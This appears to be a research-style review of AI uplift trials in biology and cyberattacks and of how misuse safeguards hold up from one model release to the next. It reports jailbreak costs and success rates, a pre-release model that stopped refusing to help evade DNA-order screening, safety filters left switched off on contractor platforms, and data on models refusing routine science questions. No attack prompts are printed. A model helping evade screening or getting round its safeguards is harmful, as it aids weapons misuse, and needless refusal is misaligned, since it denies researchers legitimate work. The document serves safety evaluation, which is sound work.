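The cost figures may be as important as the success rates. If the median attack costs $168 instead of $429, an attacker on a fixed budget can try about two and a half times as many networks. But criminals also have to choose profitable targets, collect ransoms and avoid arrest. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* disagreed about whether attackers are limited mainly by technical speed or by these operational tasks. If the operational tasks matter more, a model that breaks into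 networks twice as fast will cause much less than twice the harm.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also warns that tests that measure only attack capability leave out the help AI gives to defenders. In AISI's work on a real cloud system, a frontier model used less than £150 in tokens to find a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. A routine review would probably have missed the flaw. An attacker could have exploited it, but defenders ran the search and so had the chance to fix it first.

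In biology, test scores are an even weaker guide to harm. A rise from 60% to 80% may not help a novice who has no laboratory, while a rise of a few points could greatly help a trained scientist who is stuck on one problem. To learn how much a higher-scoring model helps, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they can do with it.

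## Controlled trials of how much models help people

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people a model and others only ordinary tools, usually a search engine, and set everyone the same task. They assign people to the groups at random, so differences in skill and motivation should roughly cancel out and a large gap in results probably comes from the model. Graders assess the work without knowing which group produced it. Participants can't be kept from knowing whether they have a model, and this may affect how hard they try.

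Researchers describe the gap in two common ways. If *p* is the success rate with the model and *q* is the success rate without it:

risk ratio = *p* / *q*

odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

If 20% of people succeed without a model and 40% succeed with one, the risk ratio is 2 but the odds ratio is about 2.7. Summaries often describe either ratio as "times better", so figures from different trials may not be comparable.

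Benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions written by knowledgeable people. They can't show whether a beginner would think to ask those questions, notice a wrong answer, or manage the work that a right answer describes. METR (2026) gives this as the reason for running a trial. o3 had beaten most virologists at troubleshooting, but it was still unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work otherwise beyond their reach. Benchmarks also have no comparison group, so they can't show how far the same person would have got with a search engine.

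### Early trials, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4

The first trials found little benefit from using a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, lists two from 2024. RAND had 15 teams play biological attackers, some with a language model and the web and others with the web alone, and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.64). If the model had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have occurred by chance 64% of the time. OpenAI ran a similar comparison using GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, and found at most mild uplift, which was also not significant. A trial with 15 teams can detect only a very large effect, and the models tested were far weaker than today's.

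Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 produced a much larger figure. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes it, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* puts the uplift at 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with it.

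It gives these ratios without a margin of error, and in groups of eight to ten, one or two unusually able people can shift the result a lot. The ratios also compare the quality of plans, not the chance that an attack would succeed, and a plan can score well on most points and still contain one mistake that would ruin it.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute checked seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

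### Novices in a laboratory

Written plans leave out the physical work, and the first trials to include it were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that compared two groups of staff without laboratory experience, one using a reasoning model and the other only the internet. The paper recommends that observers watch participants throughout, both for safety and to collect data. It also warns that recruiting a truly representative sample is probably impossible, since people who intend to make a weapon don't volunteer for studies.

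*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The research group Active Site ran it from 26 June to 22 August 2025 with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

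Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. They then worked alone, with a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The five tasks modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

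The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. Its main result is therefore weak evidence about whether models provide moderate help.

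Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned and estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but excluding the rest weakens the balance that random assignment provides.

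People with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest. People with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined transcripts of participants' conversations and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was another reason. On one task, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

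This makes the original result less reassuring, because newer models have removed part of what held the novices back. Novices might still fail, since they would still have to do the work by hand. But Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for that reason, and it was the core task that novices completed most often, even without models. Tacit knowledge may therefore be a weaker barrier than many people assume, at least for some steps.

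Even a large effect in a repeat of the trial would not mean an equally large rise in harm. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat found fivefold uplift.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the same generation and found a much larger effect. Researchers from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the model group could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.

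The main result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Average accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who used the internet but no AI scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts.

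The researchers randomly assigned people to groups only for the coding and design tasks, which 47 people with technical backgrounds did. The results for the written and multiple-choice tests came from ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. Alternating removes differences in ability between groups, but ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general.

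Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. All the participants had received the scientific paper that contained the key information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they therefore had to read the material rather than find it, which would mean that much of the models' value on other tasks came from finding the right material. This explanation is uncertain because some refusals and a mistake in the instructions also affected the task.

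### Scientists using successive Claude models

Most of these trials compare a model with the internet, so they measure what AI adds in total. To find out what one release adds, researchers have to give the new model to one group and the previous model to another, with the same task and conditions. Anthropic has come closest to doing this.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a trial with biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 flaws, any one of which would have made it fail.

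| Who did the work | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The results did not improve with every release. People averaged 1.0 more failures with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, although chance could explain that. If individual results typically differ from their group's average by two failures, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 0.9. The Opus 4.5 group could also spread its 16 hours over four days, whereas the other groups had three.

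The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups differed by 2.3 failures, about 2.7 standard errors on the same assumption, so chance is a less likely explanation. Both groups had the same amount of time. The models came out 61 days apart, which makes this the best evidence from a human trial that a single step between models can increase uplift in biology. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet.

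Fewer failures don't necessarily make success likely. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally common, only about 0.03% of procedures would have none at an average of 6.6 failures. That share would rise to 0.7% at an average of 4.3 and to 15% at 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would consider the result notable. Real failures are neither independent nor equally common, but the calculation shows how a steady fall in the average could make very little practical difference for several releases and then a large one. No participant produced a complete procedure, and Anthropic says even a perfect one would be hard for experts to carry out.

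In a trial of the same model on another task, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Independent graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model, and they considered the results similar to those for earlier models. The trial had no comparison group working without the model, so it can't show how much the model helped.

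Two months later, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported different trials instead of repeating the virus procedure. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model to plan the development of a new chemical agent, and three others had only the internet. Anthropic said the model gave significant uplift, but the plans still depended on untested physics and on production steps the model could not solve. For the biological catastrophe task, Anthropic replaced individual biologists with five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. Every plan had critical gaps. The change from individuals to teams prevents a clean comparison with Mythos Preview.

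The strongest result came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. If the six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the generalists were better. But they were not clearly worse, which is more informative because it suggests the model made up for much of the specialist knowledge they lacked.

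Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Every team had the model, so this estimate relies on the graders' judgment rather than a comparison with teams that worked without it.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Fable 5.1, which came out 84 days after Fable 5. According to the newer model's system card, two specialist teams scored slightly higher this time than three generalist teams, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. With five or six teams, one exceptional person can change the order, so the reversal doesn't mean that the newer model was less helpful. Seven of the nine participants who answered said they could not have completed the task without the model.

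### Trials of help with cyberattacks

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so a trial can more closely resemble a real attack. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted security challenges designed to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. RAND later summarised the uplift as not statistically significant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI.

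RAND then compared humans with AI agents, models that carry out a task themselves. In June 2026 it concluded that AI as of that April made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise, than the language models of 2025 had.

The follow-up used newer models than the trial, and the models did the work themselves instead of advising a person. Because both things changed at once, the follow-up can't show how much of the difference in results came from new releases and how much from handing over the whole task. This distinction hardly matters for an attacker, since someone who could not follow a model's advice in 2025 could give the entire job to an agent in 2026. By April, three months after the trial ended, the trial's main result was already a poor guide to what a novice could do.

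### Why the results conflict

The two novice trials from the o3 and Opus 4 generation are the clearest to compare because they used many of the same models. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy more than tripled, while Hong and colleagues estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times for a typical laboratory task and found no improvement in completing the core tasks. The tasks probably explain most of that gap, because a difference in model quality can't. A person at a computer can score by finding and entering the right answer, but in a laboratory they also have to handle equipment, recognise when something has gone wrong and get every stage right. The models did help people start, since those who had them asked for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

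The Active Site trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants received a working laboratory and materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous process. A novice outside the trial would face more obstacles, including some that no model can remove.

Testers have disagreed about whether models help experts or novices more. Experts ask better questions and catch more errors, and the chemistry testers of Mythos 5 reported that the model was more useful to people who knew more. Several testers of Mythos Preview had the impression that it helped most where the user knew least, though one of them warned that people may miss the model's mistakes in a field they don't know. Experts may also gain less because they can already do more unaided. The Active Site and Los Alamos trials both used novices, so they don't show how much models help trained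 people in a laboratory. Trained people matter here because they are already closer to being able to make a weapon.

Many participants did not use the models to their full ability. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Mythos Preview alone wrote virus procedures about as good as those that biologists wrote with its help. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a model problems that a novice can't describe. An uplift trial measures a person and a model together, so its result can rise without a new release if people stop overruling the models.

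The trials also differed in their safeguards. Active Site's models ran without classifiers, and Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trials, so these results concern inherent risk and may overstate how much the public versions would help. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them, though some may have had difficulty without reporting it. The tasks also included ordinary science questions and tests that leave out the most hazardous material, so a person asking openly for help with a weapon might have more difficulty.

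The smallest trials also conflict because chance affects them most. The control group in Anthropic's chemistry trial had only three people, so one exceptional chemist could have skewed its results.

### Trials that the next release overtakes

The Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, which is also the average interval between OpenAI's numbered releases from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result reflects a mixture of models that nobody used for the whole trial. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues also gained access to a new model, Opus 4, halfway through, although only 11% of them used it.

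Active Site published its results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then OpenAI had released three more numbered versions, and Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The analysis of the transcripts appeared almost nine months later. Before a laboratory trial starts, researchers also need months to recruit people, prepare the laboratory and obtain ethical approval. A developer that releases a model every two months would have to change its schedule to wait for such a trial.

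A 16-hour writing exercise over three days, including time for grading, fits between releases much more easily than a trial of physical work. Fast release therefore favours trials of planning on paper, where models already help a great deal, over trials of physical work, where the effect is more uncertain.

Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 card that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. Skipping a trial is sensible after a single small improvement, but several such improvements could add up to a large gain before anyone runs another trial.

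Researchers can partly update an old trial without rerunning it by giving participants' original questions to newer models and checking the answers, or by letting an agent attempt the task alone. Both methods are quick enough to use with every release, but neither tests whether a person can understand the advice and act on it. A developer could also keep a fixed task and grading method ready and recruit new participants for each major model, always including a group that uses the previous model. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Larger groups would make such comparisons more reliable. If individual results have a standard deviation of two failures, each group needs about 63 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one failure.

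If a trial finds substantial uplift, later models will usually give at least as much, as long as people use them in the same way and safeguards have not changed. A finding of no uplift, however, applies only to the models tested and to people who use them as the participants did.

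## Tests of safeguards from one release to the next

Most hacking tests and uplift trials ran with some or all safeguards off, but ordinary users face several layers of safeguards. Whether rapid release raises the risk that remains with them on depends on how many of them a developer has to rebuild for each model, and on whether they are always running.

### How the layers work together

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research group GovAI, sorts safeguards into changes to the model, controls on its use and tests before release. Combining safeguards helps most when they fail on different requests. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a classifier, tested separately, misses 5%. If their failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. If the model answers every request the classifier misses, 5%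 get past both, the same share as with the classifier alone.

Developers filter training data with keyword lists and classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that much of the material these filters target is also useful in medicine or computer defence, that a model can infer dangerous information from harmless facts, and that users can supply missing knowledge in their requests. A developer that trains a model on new data has to filter that data too. It also has to check the result again, because a more capable model may infer more from what is left. If the developer builds the new model by training an old one further, filtering does not remove what the old model has already learned.

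Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of good refusals, then rewarding answers preferred by people or by another model applying written principles. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this changes how the model behaves without removing the underlying ability, and later training can quickly undo the change. Developers therefore have to test refusals again after any substantial new training, even if they reuse the same refusal examples.

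A developer can put an existing classifier in front of a new model, but AISI warns that a more capable model may understand requests that a weaker classifier can't interpret. The developer therefore has to test the two together and reconsider the classifier's blocking threshold.

Account monitoring relies on patterns across many requests. The records and staff carry over to a new model, but the patterns may not. An agent that works on software for hours produces much more activity than a chat, and some of its harmless activity will look like an attack. The developer also has to connect every new product to the monitoring system.

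Identity checks let verified users, such as vaccine researchers or security staff, get help that other customers can't. A developer can reuse its list of verified users for a new model, but it has to decide again which abilities to restrict and which verified users need them.

### How testers measure safeguards

Two common measures are how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak and what share of attack attempts succeed. They measure different things, since a model can block 99% of attempts and still have a universal jailbreak that nobody has found yet.

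The universal jailbreaks AISI found produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The residual risk from someone who has such a jailbreak is therefore close to the inherent risk until the developer finds and fixes the weakness. AISI cautions that an answer that breaks the rules may be wrong, or useless to a novice.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much to strengthen them as models become more capable. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers developers five principles and a template, but results from different testers are still rarely comparable.

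### From one model to the next

The best-known evidence of progress is AISI's comparison of two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the older system's biological safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer system's safeguards took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI later estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean growth of only 2.4 times in six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures the time needed to break biological safeguards and the other the length of hacking tasks, but they at least show that safeguards can improve quickly.

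AISI did not name the developers, so part of the difference may come from comparing two companies rather than two generations of models. Seven hours is only a working day for an expert, although AISI expected a novice to need far longer. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

The improvement came more from the money and staff time developers spent on safeguards, mainly for biology, than from greater capability. AISI found that scores on a general science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack among models in a public attack competition. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A new model may therefore be much better protected against one kind of misuse than against another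 that has become just as dangerous.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that a new model had lost a protection its predecessor had. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task that measures whether an agent can evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's biological classifiers off, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and then helped, but the advice might still have worked for the original purpose.

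SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November it received updated versions, and the model now refused every request even with the classifiers off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. If SecureBio had been given only three working days before the launch, as AISI was with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI might have released the model before fixing it.

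The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout, because the classifiers blocked what the model would have answered. Testing only the finished product would therefore have missed the fault. The fault would have mattered if an attacker had got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer.

GPT-6.2 Astra was not much more capable in biology than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about three percentage points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test but, with all biological safeguards removed, scored 69.8% at evading DNA screening, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Small releases may therefore need as much safeguard testing as large ones.

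Safeguards also change while a model is available. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats the same 542 biology prompts over time. Some prompts concern hazardous topics that a model should refuse to discuss with general users, and others are harmless but may be close to hazardous topics. The table combines SecureBio's results with those for OpenAI's models.

| Developer | Model | What the test counted | Earlier | Later |
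|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | Refusals in OpenAI's jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, then early GPT-6.2 Astra | Refusals on DNA screening task, classifiers off | 100% | 2.1% |
| OpenAI | Early, then updated GPT-6.2 Astra | Refusals on DNA screening task, classifiers off | 2.1% | 100% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, retested | Hazardous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
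| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, retested | Hazardous prompts refused | About 99% | About 99% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7, retested | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% | About 80% |

Gemini's results improved without a new model. Its refusals changed from replies written by the model to blocks by Google's systems, which suggests that Google added or tightened a classifier. Grok's results worsened within about a month. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores can change from one day to the next. A launch-day test can therefore become outdated long before the next release. These few comparisons don't show a steady trend at any developer.

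### The spread between developers

Differences between companies are larger and better documented than differences between releases. In 2025, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 96% against a small model from Mistral.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, expresses the difference as a monetary cost to attackers. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or hacking. It then estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

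| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found below about $14,000 |

Jailbreaking the strongest models cost at least 240 times as much as jailbreaking Grok. FAR.AI held back some attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A cost of $14,000 might deter a lone amateur but not a state or a successful criminal group. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer fixes it.

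FAR.AI also points out that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one. A company can truthfully report an improvement every two months and still have the weakest safeguards on the market. FAR.AI found that peer developers already used defences against every weakness it identified, so companies with weaker safeguards could catch up without new research.

Results from late 2026 still vary between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. The three models in the table came out on 17 and 18 November.

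| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attacks on Google's model succeeded about four times as often as attacks on Astra in chemistry, and twice as often in biology. OpenAI released Astra and the cheaper Sol on the same day, so their scores don't measure its progress over time, but they do show that one developer's models can differ. In a public contest from 16 to 27 November, Gray Swan recorded success rates per attempt ranging from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

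Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### What a small failure rate means over many attempts

The lowest and highest scores in the Gray Swan table are 1.4% and 6.2%. They come from different subjects, chemistry and biology, but they show how quickly small failure rates add up. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another, then:

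chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Attempts | Failure rate of 1.4% | Failure rate of 6.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 13% | 47% |
| 50 | 51% | 96% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.8% |

An attacker would need 50 attempts for an even chance of success against the stronger safeguard and 11 against the weaker one. Neither would stop an attacker who could keep trying. In biology alone, where 2.9% of attempts against Astra succeed, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 77%, compared with 96% for Gemini 4 Neon.

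The lower rate is much more valuable if the developer limits the number of attempts. If account monitoring cut off an attacker after ten attempts, the chance of success would be 13% at the lower rate and 47% at the higher one. One answer is also rarely enough to make a weapon. Someone who needed 20 separate answers, and had to get past the safeguards again for each one, would need about 1,400 attempts on average at the lower rate and 320 at the higher one. That would give the developer many more chances to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because an attacker who finds one can use it to get all 20 answers.

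Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals and can build up to a request that the model would have refused at the start of the conversation. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weaker under sustained pressure. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which the technology company Cisco got past chatbots' biological safeguards within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Five independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time only if each had about a 35% chance. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the US Government Accountability Office also obtained information it judged viable for planning attacks, in covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

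Safeguards can also stop most people but fail repeatedly against a few. Alongside its November contest, Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants who sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every message had the same chance of success, anyone who sent 165 messages would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. The average participant sent over 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke a model. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but the successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that skill or a reusable technique mattered more than persistence. The formula may therefore overstate the danger from a typical novice and understate it from an expert.

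The earlier example of an attacker who tries five equally guarded models also assumes independence, which is just as doubtful there. FAR.AI's results suggest that real models are not equally guarded either.

### The cost of blocking too much

A developer could reduce these failure rates by blocking more requests, but most people who ask about biology have no harmful purpose. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested 16 combinations of models and the software around them on 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones.

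Safeguards that blocked more requests did not necessarily block the right ones. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that the commercial interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than disguised hazardous ones. LatchBio has an interest in this result because its customers want fewer refusals, but SecureBio found a similar burden on legitimate users. On 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of SecureBio's harmless biology prompts.

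A week later, after Anthropic had adjusted its classifiers to block fewer harmless requests, the figure was 56.7%, and the model still refused about 99% of hazardous prompts. A more accurate classifier can therefore improve either safety or usefulness without harming the other. But Opus 5.5 had been on sale since at least 6 October, so customers had more than three weeks of stricter blocking before the change. A developer in a hurry can launch with a cautious classifier and refine it later.

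Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks are harmless. If one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous and the rest resemble SecureBio's harmless prompts, Opus 5.5 would have blocked about 6,300 harmless requests for every dangerous one in October and about 4,400 in November. The real numbers would be much lower, because some of SecureBio's prompts are deliberately closer to the boundary than everyday questions are.

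Researchers who keep getting refusals can switch to a more permissive model. Grok 4.7 answered 97% to 99% of SecureBio's harmless prompts, but also about a fifth of the hazardous ones. Developers can instead give verified researchers a version with fewer restrictions, but this creates another way to access the model, with some safeguards turned off.

### Safeguards that were not running

Jailbreak tests can't detect a failure on a route that the testers never use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found such a failure in the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the contractor platforms until April 2026.

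The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging. As a result, nothing from these conversations reached the people or systems that review suspicious activity. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,660 each. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating fixed answers.

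Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even people seeking help with known chemical or biological weapons, the lower of its two levels of concern for such weapons. It thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them, for example in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the eleven months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were on subjects with both harmful and legitimate uses.

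The review suggests that widespread misuse is unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Someone using a red-teaming job as cover would probably have appeared among the 378 transcripts, most of which staff did not read. A random sample of 30 contained no misuse, but at 95% confidence, up to about 35 of the 378 could still involve misuse. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to detect dangerous conversations in the first place.

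Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But according to The Next Web, the company also saw an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February risk report, and it has since raised its rating of the risk for that period.

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about a second problem with the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's API and were using models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public, and no biological classifiers were in place to block misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors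 did not obtain the model's weights or customer data.

### More releases and more routes

Anthropic released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 while the classifiers were off for contractors, and none of those launches revealed the mistake. Each more capable model that contractors could use increased the harm the mistake could have caused, although fast releases did not cause it and a slower schedule would not have corrected it.

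The number of routes probably matters more than the number of launches. Suppose a company runs ten models, each available through five routes, and each of the 50 combinations has a 1% chance of a serious gap in a year. If the gaps are independent, the chance of at least one is 39%. Doubling the number of models raises the chance to 63%, but replacing old models as new ones arrive leaves it at 39%. But one faulty setting can affect many models at once, as it did at Anthropic. The chance of having any gap may therefore be lower than this calculation suggests, though the damage from one could be greater.

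In recent launches, developers have often given partners and vetted defenders separate access to less restricted versions, as with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The developer then has to make sure that each group gets the right model with the right safeguards.

Developers can reuse much of their safeguard work from one release to the next, and the same classifiers and monitoring staff can serve several models. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment. Each launch is also a chance to fix known weaknesses everywhere, although Google and Anthropic also changed their safeguards between launches.

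The tests suggest that safeguards on the best-protected models can improve as fast as new models arrive, at least in biology. They give much less reason to expect this from every developer or for hacking. AISI found that protection outside biology had generally improved less.

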